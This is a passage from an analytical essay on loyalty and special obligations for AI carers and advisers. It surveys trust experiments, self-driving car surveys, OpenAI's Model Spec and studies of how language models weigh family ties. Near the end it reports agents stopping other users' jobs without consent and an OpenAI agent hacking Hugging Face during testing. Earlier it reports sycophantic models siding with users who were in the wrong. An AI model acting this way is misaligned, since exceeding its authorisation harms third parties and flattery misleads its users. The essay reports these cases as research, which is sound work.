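| Impartial role: trustworthiness | 4.78 | 4.34 | 0.33 |

The relatives in these stories were distant, so the preference for loyalty would probably be stronger for a parent or a child. But John's choice is easier than the robot's, because one person needs help on each side and loyalty doesn't reduce total welfare. Myers and Everett (2025) report in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* that the psychologist J. S. Hughes found the same pattern in 2017 even when helping the strangers clearly did more good.

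Other experiments suggest that people want partiality in some roles and not in others. In all four studies in Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018), *The costs of being consequentialist*, participants thought that someone who favoured the greater good over people close to them was less loyal and would make a worse friend or spouse. The same research found that participants thought such a person would make a better political leader. In a later experiment with 23,000 people in 22 countries, which Myers and Everett also describe, participants put more trust in leaders who would send medicine wherever in the world it did the most good than in leaders who would reserve it for their own citizens first.

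If people apply these standards to machines, they will want loyalty from a robot that a family bought to look after Ana, and impartiality from one that the town sends to emergencies.

### Advice to put strangers first

Utilitarianism departs from common sense in at least two ways, which *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane et al., 2018) treats as separate dimensions of people's moral thinking. It permits harming one person to save others, which psychologists call instrumental harm, and it requires impartial beneficence. Ordinary people who accept one are only slightly more likely to accept the other. The paper mentions Mrs Jellyby in Dickens's *Bleak House*, who is obsessed with helping a remote African tribe and shows little concern for her own family. She would score high on impartial beneficence, but nothing suggests that she would kill one person to save others.

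Only impartial beneficence bears directly on special obligations. Myers and Everett ran four preregistered studies with 2,604 participants in the United Kingdom. Three were entirely about harm, and the other, with 1,030 participants, covered both harm and impartial beneficence.

In that study, each participant read two dilemmas and saw a different adviser respond to each. The advisers were either both human or both AI, and one gave utilitarian advice while the other gave non-utilitarian advice. In one of the dilemmas about impartial beneficence, an engineer named Janet has planned a week of volunteer building work, but her mother is stuck at home after an operation and feeling lonely. The utilitarian adviser told Janet to build houses because this would make more people happier. The other told her that "we have special duties and obligations to help those close to us". In the second dilemma,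 Simon could give his savings to an effective malaria charity or help buy a guide dog for a child at his son's school.

Participants trusted the utilitarian advisers less (standardised effect 0.42), and the effect was about the same for impartial beneficence as for harm, and for AI advisers as for human ones. They also trusted AI advisers less than human advisers who gave identical advice (0.29), and said they would blame someone more for following an AI's advice.

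Myers and Everett asked participants for their own view of each dilemma before showing them advice. In the impartial beneficence dilemmas, 67% preferred the partial option and 22% the utilitarian one. When the analysis controlled for whether each participant agreed with the advice, the extra distrust of impartial advisers disappeared (−0.03, far from statistically significant). In the harm dilemmas, a smaller effect of 0.11 remained, and it was stronger for human advisers than for AI.

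So people seem to distrust an adviser who tells Janet to leave her mother mainly because they think the advice is wrong. They don't appear to draw a further conclusion about the adviser's character, whereas they do when someone recommends killing one person to save several. A company offering this advice would still have a problem, since most of its customers would disagree with it. But a critic of utilitarianism can't cite the distrust as independent evidence for special obligations, because it largely reflects participants' existing belief in them.

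The evidence is also fairly narrow, because it comes from two dilemmas and only Janet's involves a close tie. In the other, Simon has little if any special obligation to his son's classmate.

### Whether people expect machines to be utilitarian

Participants in the same study also rated utilitarian advice as less surprising when it came from an AI, and partial advice as less surprising when it came from a human. In another of Myers and Everett's studies, 377 people compared four advisers on whether a man should kill a colleague to stop a bomb from killing everyone else in the building. When asked which adviser was most likely to be an AI, 48.5% chose the one who always recommended the killing, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

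In the same study, one adviser always rejected the killing, while another rejected it when it would save five people but recommended it when it would save about a thousand. Participants agreed with both about equally but trusted the first more. A robot that stays with Ana except in disasters might therefore earn less trust than one that always stays, even from people who approve of the exception. This is a guess, though, because leaving a patient is very different from killing a colleague.

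Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether people hold robots to a more utilitarian standard. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* describes work by Bertram Malle and colleagues, in which participants found it more permissible for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one person to save four. Participants also blamed the robot almost as much for doing nothing as for acting, but blamed humans much more for acting than for doing nothing. Takanori Komatsu and colleagues found no such difference between robots and humans.

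A sea rescue experiment described in *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* points the other way. Two drunk people have caused an accident, and a rescuer can save either them or a single innocent victim. Participants judged a robot badly if it saved the two, but accepted either choice from a human lifeguard. They apparently wanted the robot to consider who was at fault, a fact about the past that JEREMY's sum does not include.

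### A personal adviser that stays impartial

*Whose agent are you?* reports two experiments, with 492 participants in total, on advice about dividing money. Participants expected a human adviser to put the advisee's interests first, but expected an algorithm to recommend a more equal split, even when the advisee would get less.

The second experiment described the advisers as either "Institutional" or "Personal". Participants expected more impartiality from institutional advisers, whether human or algorithmic. They expected a personal human adviser to favour the advisee, but they expected the algorithm to stay impartial even when the experimenters called it personal. So a company can't assume that calling its product a companion will make people expect loyalty from it.

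This seems to conflict with Myers and Everett's results, since people expect machines to be impartial but put more trust in those that recommend partiality. The two findings are compatible if "expect" means "predict", because someone can predict that a bank will refuse a loan without thinking that it should. Myers and Everett suggest that people may dislike machines making moral decisions partly because they expect the machines to be consistently utilitarian.

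The experiments also involve different relationships. Janet's adviser has to decide how much weight to give her duty to her mother, while the adviser in the money experiments has to decide whether to favour its user, who has no duty to keep the larger share. A person could consistently want a machine to take family duties seriously but not to help its user get more of the money. An equal split is also not necessarily the utilitarian one, because giving most of the money to whoever needs it most might produce the most total welfare.

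People may even welcome a machine's lack of loyalty in some jobs. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) proposes that AI has an advantage over humans in moral compliance work because people suspect it of fewer ulterior motives. One of its studies tested this with 299 people in a consumer banking setting. If the proposal is right, the advantage could disappear if customers learned that the company had tuned the machine to serve the company's interests.

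### Good reasons and permission to act

Williams's complaint was about reasons, and a recent experiment suggests that people care about an AI adviser's reasons as well as its conclusions. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had 121 people in the United States and Britain fill in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas. One was whether to prepare for a work presentation or go to a close friend's birthday party.

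Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. The first recommended the option that fit the participant's values and used those values to justify it. The second recommended the same option but gave reasons the participant valued less. The third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite option. For example, it might tell a parent who puts family first to take a promotion, because the extra money would help provide for the children.

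Participants chose the third adviser most often, in 40% of cases, when asked which one they would consult. This was a modest lead of about 10 percentage points over the adviser who shared only the decision, and 8 points over the one who shared both. Park and colleagues also worked out the "right" decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may have preferred the option that the third adviser recommended. But the result suggests that an adviser can disagree with people and keep their interest if it starts from what they care about. A utilitarian adviser that told Janet to go and build houses might do better if it first took her mother's loneliness seriously as a reason to stay.

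Participants then considered using the same advisers for new tasks. Their preferences shifted towards the adviser that shared both their reasons and their decision, although none of the three was consistently the favourite. The share who wanted no AI adviser rose from 12% when the adviser would be consulted to 38% when it would act on their behalf.

### Cars that protect their passengers

A self-driving car acts for its passengers, and in an unavoidable crash it might have to choose between them and people on the road. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys on this choice, with 1,928 participants in the United States.

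In the first survey (182 people), 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Respondents also rated how cars should be programmed, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise deaths), and the median rating was 85. The second survey (451 people) varied the number of pedestrians. Approval of the sacrifice averaged 23% when it would save only one pedestrian, and rose with the number of lives saved.

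The third survey (259 people) asked participants to imagine riding with someone else, such as a family member. Those who imagined riding with a family member rated the sacrifice as less moral than those who imagined riding alone, but the average rating was still above the midpoint. Participants were nevertheless less willing to buy a car that minimised deaths than one that protected its passengers, with median likelihoods of 19 and 50 on a scale up to 100. In the fourth survey (267 people), participants divided 100 points among several programs. The car that would kill its own passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but only 33 as one to buy.

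These answers support the objection less than they might seem to. People who protect themselves are acting from self-interest, not a special obligation. A parent who wants the car to protect a child does have such an obligation, but participants tended to call it moral to sacrifice a family member to save many lives. A defender of special obligations can accept that, because ten or twenty deaths may outweigh what the car's owner owes to one person. The surveys are better evidence that people want a machine acting for them to be more partial than they think morality requires.

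These findings also fit one of Parfit's many-person dilemmas. Each buyer does better with a car that protects its passengers, whatever others buy, but everyone might be safer if all cars minimised deaths. A law could in principle solve this, but in the fifth survey (376 people) average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of the scale. In the sixth (393 people), the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

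Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that a law requiring utilitarian cars could increase deaths by delaying a safer technology. Suppose, for illustration, that 59% of a million drivers would buy a self-driving car without the law and 21% with it, and that every 100,000 such cars prevent 10 deaths a year. The law would then mean 380,000 fewer cars and 38 more deaths a year. It would reduce total deaths only if the utilitarian program saved more than 38 people a year in the rare crashes where the car has to choose whom to save. A utilitarian regulator might therefore permit cars that favor their passengers, for much the same reason that a utilitarian company might install "always stay" in its care robots.

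The size of the gap is uncertain. People's ratings of how likely they are to buy something don't translate directly into sales, and Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the ratings in their surveys reflected public feeling when the issue was very new. A commentary, also titled *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that the scenarios gave participants only partial information, and that researchers should ask people both which cars they would buy and which they would want others to buy. The fourth survey had come close to asking both questions, and the gap still appeared.

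*Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* describes experiments by Frank and colleagues in which people who took the passenger's perspective were more willing to sacrifice a pedestrian than people who took the pedestrian's. But most people favoured sacrificing the passenger even when they took the passenger's perspective. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* notes that in a large international survey, people in a "Western" group of countries had a much stronger preference for saving the most lives than people in an "Eastern" group that included Japan, China and India.

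Carmakers may design their cars to suit their customers' preferences. According to *All things equal*, an interview study with self-driving car experts, Mercedes-Benz announced that it would put its cars' occupants ahead of other road users. Only a few of the experts interviewed favoured giving occupants this priority.

### Trust is not evidence of good advice

These experiments can help a company predict whether people will accept, trust and perhaps buy a machine. A utilitarian needs this information too, because lost trust and unsold safety equipment reduce welfare. But the popularity of partiality can't show that it is right. Godwin knew that most people would save their own mothers, and he thought they were mistaken.

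People can like advice that takes their side even when it does harm. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong, but on average the models told them they were not in 51% of cases. In two experiments, AI that sided with its users made them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they also trusted it more.

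Those users may have owed somebody an apology. If so, the machine favored its user at the expense of what Ross would call the user's duty of reparation, and the user trusted it for doing so. An adviser that took account of special obligations would sometimes have to tell people what they owed to others, and might lose some trust as a result. Myers and Everett argue more generally that making people trust an adviser more can make its advice worse, and the adviser therefore less worthy of trust.

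Expectations can still affect what a company owes if its duties depend on reliance, as in Lange's account. If Ana assumes that any algorithm will treat everyone alike, she may never have relied on her robot's loyalty, and its departure may not break any assurance she thought she had. But if the robot has told Ana for two years that it will always be there for her, what most people expect of algorithms is a poor guide to what she expects of it.

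## How AI assistants are instructed, and how they judge conflicts of loyalty

Ana's robot is imaginary, but hundreds of millions of people already use AI assistants that advise them and sometimes act for them. The developers publish documents describing how the assistants should behave. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its own a constitution.

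### Whose instructions count

OpenAI published its current Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists its values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls the first the foundation, and describes it as understanding people and helping them pursue what matters to them. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the intentions that matter are those of users, developers and OpenAI itself. OpenAI doesn't tell its models to maximise total welfare. A model that follows the Spec starts from what these parties want it to do, rather than from the interests of everyone its act affects, as a utilitarian machine would.

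The Spec ranks those parties' instructions by authority. Last year's version (OpenAI, 2025) has five levels. Root rules come from the Spec itself, and nobody can override them. System rules set by OpenAI come next, followed by instructions from developers (the companies that build products on OpenAI's models) and then instructions from users. Guidelines come last, and a model can drop them if the context suggests that the user would want it to. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found this chain of command "fundamentally unchanged".

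Suppose a company builds Ana's robot on one of OpenAI's models. The company is then the developer, Ana is the user, and the three strangers are neither. If Ana tells the robot to stay, that counts as an instruction. If the strangers shout for help, the robot learns that they need help, but the 2025 text gives them no authority over what it does.

But Ana's protection depends on the company. A developer's instructions override a user's, so the company could tell the robot to leave whenever leaving would produce more welfare. The chain of command by itself wouldn't prevent this, and the robot would then be applying JEREMY's formula under the Spec.

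The ranking also determines whose instructions count, which is different from whose welfare counts. If Ana's sister set up the robot and gives it orders, the sister is the user, and Ana may be just one of the people its work affects. But the weighted formula gives Ana's welfare more weight no matter who gives the orders.

### What the assistant owes other people

OpenAI doesn't want its models to be loyal in the way Russell's robot Robbie is loyal to Harriet. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the Spec in which a user tells ChatGPT to use any means to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled. The airline's customer service replies that it makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. ChatGPT isn't allowed to invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay.

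In another example, a model booking a business trip may not exceed its $4,000 budget, even if spending more would serve the user's interests. The model has to stay within what the user authorised, so it isn't supposed to maximise the user's welfare either.

Some of the examples involve duties the user owes to someone else. In one, a user's friend Leo has recently stopped drinking, and ChatGPT writes a birthday invitation to ramen and mini-golf that doesn't mention his sobriety. Leo has no authority over ChatGPT, but the user presumably owes him discretion as a friend, and ChatGPT helps the user fulfill that duty.

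The company's interests can also conflict with the user's. Lange warned that a developer might tune an assistant to keep people engaged. OpenAI sides with the user in at least one case: it forbids ChatGPT to push a paid subscription on people who say they are short of money and whose needs are modest.

For everyone else, the relevant values are harm minimisation and care. Newsroom America reports that minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. Those norms could include special obligations, such as nurses' professional duties not to abandon their patients.

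These rules seem to be mostly about harm that a model would cause. In 2025 OpenAI said one of its goals was to prevent its models from "causing serious harm to users or others", and described its root rules as mostly prohibitions. If Ana's robot stays with her, the strangers go without help, but the robot hasn't harmed them in this sense. OpenAI therefore distinguishes robbing a stranger for Ana's sake from failing to help him, which the weighted sum couldn't do. But a machine that only had to avoid causing harm could still walk past the person having a heart attack.

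OpenAI has also weakened a rule that can protect other people. Controlling side effects was a root-level principle but is now a user-level one, so users can explicitly override it. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the change came with clearer guidance on authorisation and trade-offs. Mowshowitz regretted the change, though it may make little practical difference given what users could already authorise.

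### Asking before deciding

In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against models that reach their own conclusions about a user's true wishes or society's future and act on them, because this takes the choice away from people. A utilitarian machine would act this way if it were sure it knew best. OpenAI's model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, or that a harder choice would better serve the user's deeper commitments. But it may not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

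In Ana's case, this suggests an action that nobody entered into JEREMY's form. The robot could tell her about the three strangers and ask whether she minds if it goes. If she agrees, she has released the robot, and nobody has broken a commitment to her. If she refuses, the robot stays, unless the company has told it otherwise or a root rule applies. Asking seems a good procedure when there is time and Ana can understand the question. It works less well if her memory is failing or she is asleep, and it lets one person decide what happens to three others.

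### Sum, weighting or duties

The Spec is a mixture of several of the designs that philosophers and engineers have proposed.

| Part of the Spec | Kind of design | What it could mean for Ana's robot |
|---|---|---|
| Root rules | Constraints | It can't commit crimes for her |
| Chain of command | A ranking of instructions | The company's orders override hers |
| Faithfulness to human intent | A duty to particular people | It helps her do what she wants to do |
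| Harm minimisation and care | General duties without fixed weights | It takes the strangers' situation into account |

OpenAI wants models to consider consequences, but it doesn't give them a scale for adding one person's gains to another's losses or assign extra weight to users.

This leaves the gap the Andersons saw in Ross's theory, because a list of values doesn't settle what to do when those values conflict. The chain of command helps when two *instructions* conflict, but Ana's wish and the strangers' need aren't both instructions. OpenAI tries to fill the gap with examples. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The airline example supports him, since almost any moral theory would forbid inventing a death to save $150.

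Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution with OpenAI's principles, which he describes as deontological, meaning that they are rules about how to act. He thinks the new Spec has, if anything, widened the difference. An emphasis on character resembles the Confucian, role-based approach rather than a sum or a weighting. It also shares that approach's weakness, because two good carers could disagree about whether to leave Ana. A developer can combine good character with firm limits and duties to users, so "mixture" is probably the best label for the constitution too.

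### Reporting a friend or a parent

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes, so the documents are a limited guide to what assistants do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) reports a direct test of how language models treat loyalty. The researchers gave six models short scenarios in which someone witnesses a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a family member commit a crime. The crimes were fraud, burglary and assault, each at four levels of severity. Fraud ranged from padding an expense claim by $20 to padding a budget by $20,000, and assault from a shove in a hallway to a beating that broke bones.

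The researchers asked three questions about these scenarios: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and "Do you report it in that situation?" Variations in wording brought the total to 1,296 prompts, or 432 for each question. The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, Qwen3 30B A3B Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.1.

On average, the models judged reporting to be right in more than 90% of cases and said they would report in more than 90%. But they predicted that people would report in only about half. For all three questions, their answers favoured reporting more often when the crime was serious and less often when the tie was close. Closeness affected their predictions more than their other answers.

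When o3-mini was asked about a best friend who had broken into a house to steal valuables, it answered that reporting him was right because personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the responsibility to act. When asked whether people do report a friend in that situation, it answered no, because loyalty and the fear of betraying him may override the impulse to report him.

For every model, the median rate of judging that reporting was right was above 0.9. Each median covers 16 combinations of closeness and severity, and only four of these involve family. The rates for all four could be much lower without pulling the median below 0.9, so the medians don't show that the models nearly always think people should report their own relatives.

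The overall average implies that the models judged it right to report family in more than roughly 60% of cases. If they had judged it right in 60% of those cases, and in every case involving strangers, acquaintances and friends, the average would have been (12 × 1 + 4 × 0.6) ÷ 16 = 0.9, but the actual average was higher. So the models leaned towards reporting relatives, though perhaps less heavily than the medians suggest.

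### Insensitive, or acting on principle

The researchers interpret the gap between the models' predictions and their decisions as a lack of social sensitivity. The models can represent the pull of loyalty, because it appears in their predictions, but they fall back on rigid rules when they decide. The researchers warn that advice from such models may feel detached from how people reason and act. They also call systematically discounting loyalty "culturally selective", because people in parts of East and South Asia often put more emphasis on duties that depend on relationships. They cite a proposal that AI developers consider *viśeṣa-dharma*, or context-specific duty, as well as universal principles.

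A simpler reading is that the models act on what they judge to be right. A woman might expect most of her colleagues to overlook a friend's fraud, think they shouldn't, and report it herself. She would not be inconsistent, and many people would admire her. The prediction that most witnesses will protect their friends shows that loyalty is a strong motive, but not that witnesses owe their friends silence.

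Whether a man owes his brother silence about a crime probably depends on the crime. Few defenders of special obligations would say he must hide that his brother beat someone and broke their bones. The case for not reporting the brother is much stronger if he padded an expense claim by $20. The models were less inclined to report minor crimes, so they weren't applying a rule regardless of the circumstances.

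The wording of the prompts also favours the simpler reading. In the main version, "someone" witnesses a crime and the culprit is, for example, "their parent". The model must then say whether "you" report it. Read literally, the prompt makes the culprit somebody else's parent, and even a firm believer in special obligations would not expect the model to treat protecting that parent as a duty. Some models may have answered as if they were the witness, but the prompt doesn't tell them to.

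The models weren't obviously being utilitarian either. Suppose reporting the $20 fraud would very likely leave the brother somewhat worse off, a score of −0.8 in JEREMY, and would benefit his employer by only 0.2. A utilitarian would then keep quiet for a brother or a stranger, unless deterring other fraud was worth more than 0.6. So an impartial rule that everyone should report crimes can conflict with utilitarianism as well as with loyalty.

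The supporting evidence is uneven. The researchers counted morally loaded words in the models' explanations and found that loyalty words made up a larger share of them as the tie got closer, especially in the predictions. But their list of loyalty words includes "family", so a model that wrote "family ties should make no difference" would be counted as mentioning loyalty. They did find consistent patterns with a classifier that scores the text as a whole.

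They also compared the models with four people who annotated 80 of the scenarios, and found strong correlations. However, the annotators judged whether the witness *should* report each crime, so this comparison can't show how well the models predict what witnesses actually do.

How developers train a model seems to matter too. The researchers gave the same kind of prompts to four variants of OLMo, a family of open models. One variant judged reporting right in about 84% of cases and predicted that people would report in 11%, but said that it would report in only 53%. Another predicted that people would report more often (75%) than it judged they should (58%). So not all language models make decisions that closely match their judgments.

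### Breaking a rule to save family

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) studied cases where breaking a moral rule would help someone in need, a more sympathetic form of loyalty than shielding a criminal. They built a dataset called Contextual MoralChoice from 302 dilemmas about rules such as "Do not kill". In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader.

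They then altered the dilemmas in up to three ways while keeping the available acts the same. One change made the people in need close to the person choosing, so that the hostages became "your family". Another described suffering vividly, for example by mentioning terrified screams. Another stated the benefits of breaking the rule, with a phrase such as "to prevent greater loss of life". For each change, Sauter and Schirmer calculated

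shift = P(break the rule, altered version) − P(break the rule, original version)

A shift of 0.10 means that a model became 10 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

They tested 22 models from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba, asking about each version 60 times with different question forms and both orders of the options. In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 generally kept to the rule. The changes made nearly all the models more willing to break it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The shift was about as large for models that had strongly favoured the rule as for undecided ones.

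Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. Each person saw only one version of any dilemma.

| Change to the dilemma | Average shift among people | Size of the average shift among models |
|---|---|---|
| The person in need is family or otherwise close | 0.122 | Smallest |
| Vivid description of suffering | 0.105 | Middle |
| Benefits stated explicitly | 0.083 | Largest |

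Closeness influenced people's judgments most, while spelling out the benefits had more influence on most models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception and responded most strongly to emotional and relational changes.

JEREMY ignores relationships, so it would show no shift if the hostages became someone's family, apart from any extra grief. It would also show no shift when the benefits were stated, because the outcome is the same in both versions and the user should already have entered it. A model that changes its answer when someone mentions a benefit it could have worked out for itself is responding to emphasis, or perhaps guessing that more is at stake than it had assumed. The table therefore does not show that people are partial and the models are utilitarian.

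The average shift for closeness was also clearly above zero among the models. This and the fall in reporting rates for friends and relatives suggest that the models give relationships some weight, though apparently less than people do. The comparison with people is fairly uncertain because the gap between 0.122 and 0.083 is only about 4 percentage points and comes from 20 dilemmas.

A model could match people's average shift and still make exceptions in different dilemmas than people do. Sauter and Schirmer checked for this by correlating each model's shifts with people's across the dilemmas. They report figures for the best-matched model from each of six providers.

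| Model | Agreement with people on the original dilemmas | Correlation of shifts: stated benefits | Correlation of shifts: closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 45% | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B | 35% | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45% | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 60% | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 65% | 0.40 | 0.28 |

With 20 dilemmas, a correlation of this kind has to reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of the six correlations for closeness does. Closeness strongly affected Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers, for example, but there was little sign that it did so in the same dilemmas where it affected people's. A company that wanted an adviser to respect family ties would need to know which ties influence the model and in what circumstances, as well as how often they do.

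Developers may be able to adjust this sensitivity. Sauter and Schirmer raised and lowered it by activation steering, changing a model's internal activity while it produces an answer. They suggest that a legal system might need less sensitivity to context and a personal assistant more. Developers could use steering to give relationships more or less weight without writing down a formula, but somebody would still have to decide how much.

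### From answers to conduct

A model has no family, so a question about "your family" requires it to play a part. Its answer may reflect what it would recommend to a person, what it has learned people say, or what it takes to be the expected answer. This ambiguity matters less when the model is used as an adviser, because its answers are then its conduct. A user who asks ChatGPT whether to report his brother asks much the same question as the whistleblowing researchers did, and he will read the reasons as well as the verdict. But he would probably explain the circumstances at length and could argue back, whereas the researchers required a yes or no and a short reason.

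It matters more for agents that act for users. Neither experiment gave a model a user to serve, a promise to keep or anything to do. The shared-computing tests by Paliskara and colleagues come closer, because each agent worked for one user and some agents stopped other users' jobs without consent. This is a conflict between a user and third parties, though nobody had a special claim to the computers.

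An agent can also give its task too much priority. OpenAI disclosed that one of its autonomous agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing, according to CNA. A model might answer in a questionnaire that people should report burglars, and still break into a computer system when that helps it finish a job. In the new Spec, OpenAI tells its models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when the task looks like a test, unless explicitly told otherwise.

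The models named in the two questionnaire experiments all date from 2025 or earlier, before the current Spec, so the results can't show whether OpenAI's latest instructions work. There is also no simple trend to extrapolate to newer models, because Sauter and Schirmer found that context had less effect on newer proprietary models from OpenAI and Anthropic than on older ones, but more effect on newer open models such as Llama and DeepSeek.

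A better test would resemble the rescue experiment with five planners, but with current language models in control. Researchers could assign an agent to one person, let it promise to help her, and then put several strangers in need. As in the second swap of Ana and Bea, they could then swap her gains and losses with a stranger's while keeping the assignment and promise the same, and see whether the agent changed its choice.
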